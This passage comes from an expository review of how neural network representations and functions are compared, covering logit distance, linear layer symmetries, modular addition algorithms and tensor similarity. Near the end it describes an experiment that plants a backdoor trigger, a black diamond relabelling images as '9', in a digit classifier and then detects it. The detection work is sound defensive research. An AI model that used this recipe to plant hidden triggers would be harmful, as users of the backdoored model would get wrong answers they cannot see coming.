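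Nielsen and colleagues found this kind of reordering in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only two numbers in the last representation. In one network the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. Ordinary training can therefore reorder clusters, but the two networks' output probabilities were not nearly equal, because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Reordering is also more likely to matter in such a small representation, because each class in a ring has only two neighbours, whereas a representation with hundreds of numbers can place ten classes equally far apart.

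A stricter measure of how close the outputs are can guarantee similar representations. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare two networks' label scores before the networks turn them into probabilities. They shift each network's scores to average zero on every input, then define the logit distance, d, as the root mean square difference between the two sets of scores. They proved that if d is small enough, the mean canonical correlation must be high.

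The KL divergence limits the logit distance only if no label's probability ever falls below some minimum τ, in which case

d² ≤ (4·(log τ)²/τ) · KL

With 50,000 possible tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing, even when the divergence is only 0.0001.

This matters for distillation, where developers usually train the new network, the student, to minimise the KL divergence from its teacher. In the 2026 experiments, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher's representation. Students trained to match the scores preserved these concepts better.

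### Rearranging a hidden layer

These theorems concern only the last representation. Earlier layers have more freedom, because later layers can undo whatever an earlier one does. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom there is in the simplest case, a network with two layers and no nonlinear operations. Its output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers and W₁x is the hidden representation. For any invertible matrix Q,

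(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

so we can insert Q after the first layer and its inverse before the second without changing any output.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs that simply copies its inputs, so that h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = h₂. Writing each matrix row by row, let

Q = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and Q⁻¹ = [[1, −2], [0, 1]]

The hidden units become h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = x₂. The outputs become y₁ = h₁ − 2h₂, which is still x₁, and y₂ = h₂, which is still x₂. But the similarity between the hidden vectors has changed. In the original network, the hidden vectors for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0. In the new one, they are (1, 0) and (2, 1), with a dot product of 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.89.

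A hidden layer with spare units can vary even more, since it can carry information that doesn't affect the output. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose hidden representations of the training examples form the outline of an elephant, even though its outputs are as accurate as possible.

Some solutions are much more constrained. Braun and colleagues divide the networks that fit the training data as well as possible into four overlapping groups. Their formulas show whether each group determines the network's outputs along directions where the training data do not vary.

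| Solution | Additional requirement | Do the data fix the hidden similarity table? | Do the data fix the outputs on all inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | No | No |
| Least-squares | Smallest overall function, W₂W₁ | No | Yes |
| Minimum representation-norm | Smallest hidden activations and second-layer weights | Yes | No |
| Minimum weight-norm | Smallest weights in both layers | Yes | Yes |

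Here "smallest" means having the smallest sum of squares. Braun and colleagues call a hidden representation task-specific if the training data determine its similarity table, and task-agnostic otherwise. The two task-specific groups generally have different tables, so two networks, one from each group, can compute the same function and still have an imperfect RSA score.

Noise explains why a network might end up in one group rather than another. Random noise in the inputs passes through both layers, so the expected increase in the loss is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², the sum of squared entries of the combined matrix. Robustness to this noise therefore selects the least-squares solutions, but their hidden layers can still take almost any form because inserting Q and its inverse leaves W₂W₁ unchanged. Accuracy on new data also depends only on W₂W₁, so it doesn't constrain the hidden layer either.

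Noise in the weights is different because it enters each layer separately. The hidden activations multiply any error in W₂, while W₂ multiplies any error in W₁. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the expected loss rises with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X is the table of training inputs. If the training inputs in the example are (1, 0) and (0, 1), this sum is 4 for the original network and 12 after inserting Q. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise it, so robustness to parameter noise forces a task-specific representation.

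This still doesn't guarantee that two networks use the same input features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training. A hidden unit that reads only x₁ has the same activations as one that reads only x₂, and both can feed the same second layer, so the two networks are equally robust to parameter noise. A unit that puts a weight of ½ on each input is less sensitive to input noise than either, because its squared weights sum to ½ instead of 1. In a linear network, then, robustness to parameter noise constrains the hidden representation, while robustness to input noise constrains the input features.

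Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits. They made its hidden activations on 1,024 training images form a picture of two elephants without changing its prediction for any training image. They also altered networks while exactly preserving their outputs on the training data, for example by adding neurons that had no effect on the output or by splitting a neuron's contribution between two copies. Most of these changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights.

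The theory describes which solutions exist but doesn't predict which ones training finds. In the digit experiment, networks that began training with small weights had task-specific representations, and many developers penalize large weights. Small initial weights and this penalty may help explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations. If so, high RSA scores between such networks partly reflect a shared bias toward small weights.

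### Two meanings of functional similarity

Braun and colleagues conclude that two networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) appear to contradict the first claim in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but that the converse doesn't hold.

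The two papers define both terms differently. For Braun and colleagues, a network's function is what it actually outputs, and its representation is similar to another's if the two similarity tables match. Almudévar and Ortega define both kinds of similarity by information. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task Y if, once we know either one, the other adds no information about Y:

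I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

Two representations are representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input X. They must then also contain the same information about anything we can calculate from X, including Y, the correct answer to a task.

Two networks can have the same hidden units, x₁ and x₂, while one outputs x₁ and the other outputs x₂. For Braun and colleagues, these networks have the same representation but different functions. Almudévar and Ortega count them as functionally similar, because a new output layer could recover x₁ or x₂ from either network. Inserting Q into the copying network reverses the disagreement about representations, because it changes the similarity table but, since Q is invertible, preserves the information.

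Real output layers can't extract all the information in a representation, so Almudévar and Ortega also define a version limited to what a chosen class of predictors, such as linear ones, can use. This connects their theory to stitching, where one network's representation is fed into another network. The gap between the stitched network's loss and the original's measures how much usable information about the task that representation lacks. A successful stitch in one direction shows only that one representation contains the other's usable information about the task, so their definition requires success in both directions.

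Tests of the theory covered 58 image networks and 12,459 comparisons between layers. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the chance that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept that much accuracy. On CIFAR-100, representations almost always looked more functionally similar when the task was to name one of 20 broad categories rather than one of 100 classes. Two networks may therefore both identify an image as an animal but keep different information about which animal it is.

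The guarantee doesn't cover which input features a network uses. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, a representation of either contains all the information in the other, so by these definitions the two representations are similar in both senses.

### One algorithm or two for modular addition

Modular addition avoids this problem because researchers can test every input. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers between 0 and 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Many reached perfect accuracy, yet they seemed to use two different algorithms.

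Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, so that the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a fixed angle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points, as we do when we work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one point by those of the other. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two. For all pairs with the same sum, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, so the direction of the line gives the answer. The Pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which ordinary layers can compute easily, rather than multiplication.

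The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are different. The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c reflect this:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. Real networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

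Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed, uniform attention and one with ordinary, trainable attention. When they isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The Pizza algorithm also implies that scores respond in the same way to changes in either input. To test this, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for the two inputs, which averaged 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with trainable attention. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other.

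These networks agree on every answer but not on every probability, so the theorem by Roeder and colleagues doesn't imply that their representations match. Researchers disagree about whether the representations differ as much as Zhong and colleagues believed.

One reply is that the two algorithms are versions of a more general one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several groups together narrow it to one. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only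 with the logarithm of the modulus. Clock and Pizza networks both fit this description, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

This unifies the networks by describing them less precisely, which leaves room for real differences in the details. *On the geometry and topology of representations* makes the stronger claim that the details match too. It models each first-layer neuron as the sum of two waves, one for each input:

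cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal for each neuron, the layer's activations form a disc, as the midpoints do in the Pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ vary independently, the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Under the paper's assumptions, the activations cannot form the circle that the Clock algorithm needs.

The paper then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In a group of neurons from the supposed Clock network, two directions explained over 99% of the variance and formed the same disc as in the Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed and trainable attention had very similar distributions of φ and ψ, though the small difference was statistically significant. A fourth design, which received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, formed a torus. The paper counts this as the same family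 of solutions because a disc is a linear projection of a torus.

This is good evidence against a separate Clock representation in the first layer, but the networks still differ in how their scores respond to the two inputs. The evidence also doesn't cover other solutions that Zhong and colleagues found. Only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers, and about 12% or less of the deeper ones did. Anyone who claims that all networks learn one algorithm would also have to explain these other solutions.

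### Comparing functions without data

For some networks, researchers can compare the outputs on all possible inputs by calculation instead of testing. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that use multiplication instead of the usual nonlinear operations. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so the whole network is a polynomial. Two polynomials are equal for all inputs only if their coefficients are equal after combining like terms such as x₁x₂ and x₂x₁. For example, a network that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and one that computes x₁·x₁ − x₂·x₂ have different weights but the same coefficients.

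Their measure, tensor similarity, is equivalent to comparing the two networks' outputs f(x) and g(x) on random inputs:

similarity = E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[‖f(x)‖²] · E[‖g(x)‖²])

where E is the average over inputs whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. The method calculates this average exactly from the weights, layer by layer, without generating any inputs. The score is 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input.

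For two networks that each output a single weighted sum of the inputs, this score equals the cosine similarity of their input gradients. Co-occurring features therefore can't inflate either measure, but both count differences that never matter in practice, such as different weights on pixels that never vary.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether the measure could detect a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a network's answer when a trigger appears. They trained a network to read house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They saved copies of the network throughout training and calculated how much more similar two copies were when both came from the same stage than when one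 came from before the diamonds were added and the other from after.

| What the researchers compared | Gap in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, matched position by position | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but using them required already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge, and comparing one output at a time indicated which digit was involved.

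All the copies in this test came from one training run, which makes a sudden change easier to notice. Two separately trained networks might score low for many harmless reasons, including differences in how they respond to random noise that looks nothing like a house number. The score also doesn't measure whether two networks compute the same function in the same way, because it was designed not to depend on how each network arranges the computation internally.

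The method's main restriction is that it cannot compare models containing operations that are not polynomials, such as the softmax in ordinary attention, and most leading models contain such operations. In their largest test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a two-layer attention model trained on text. They cite evidence that polynomial networks can perform about as well as standard ones, but unless developers adopt polynomial networks, researchers will have to keep comparing most models on chosen inputs.
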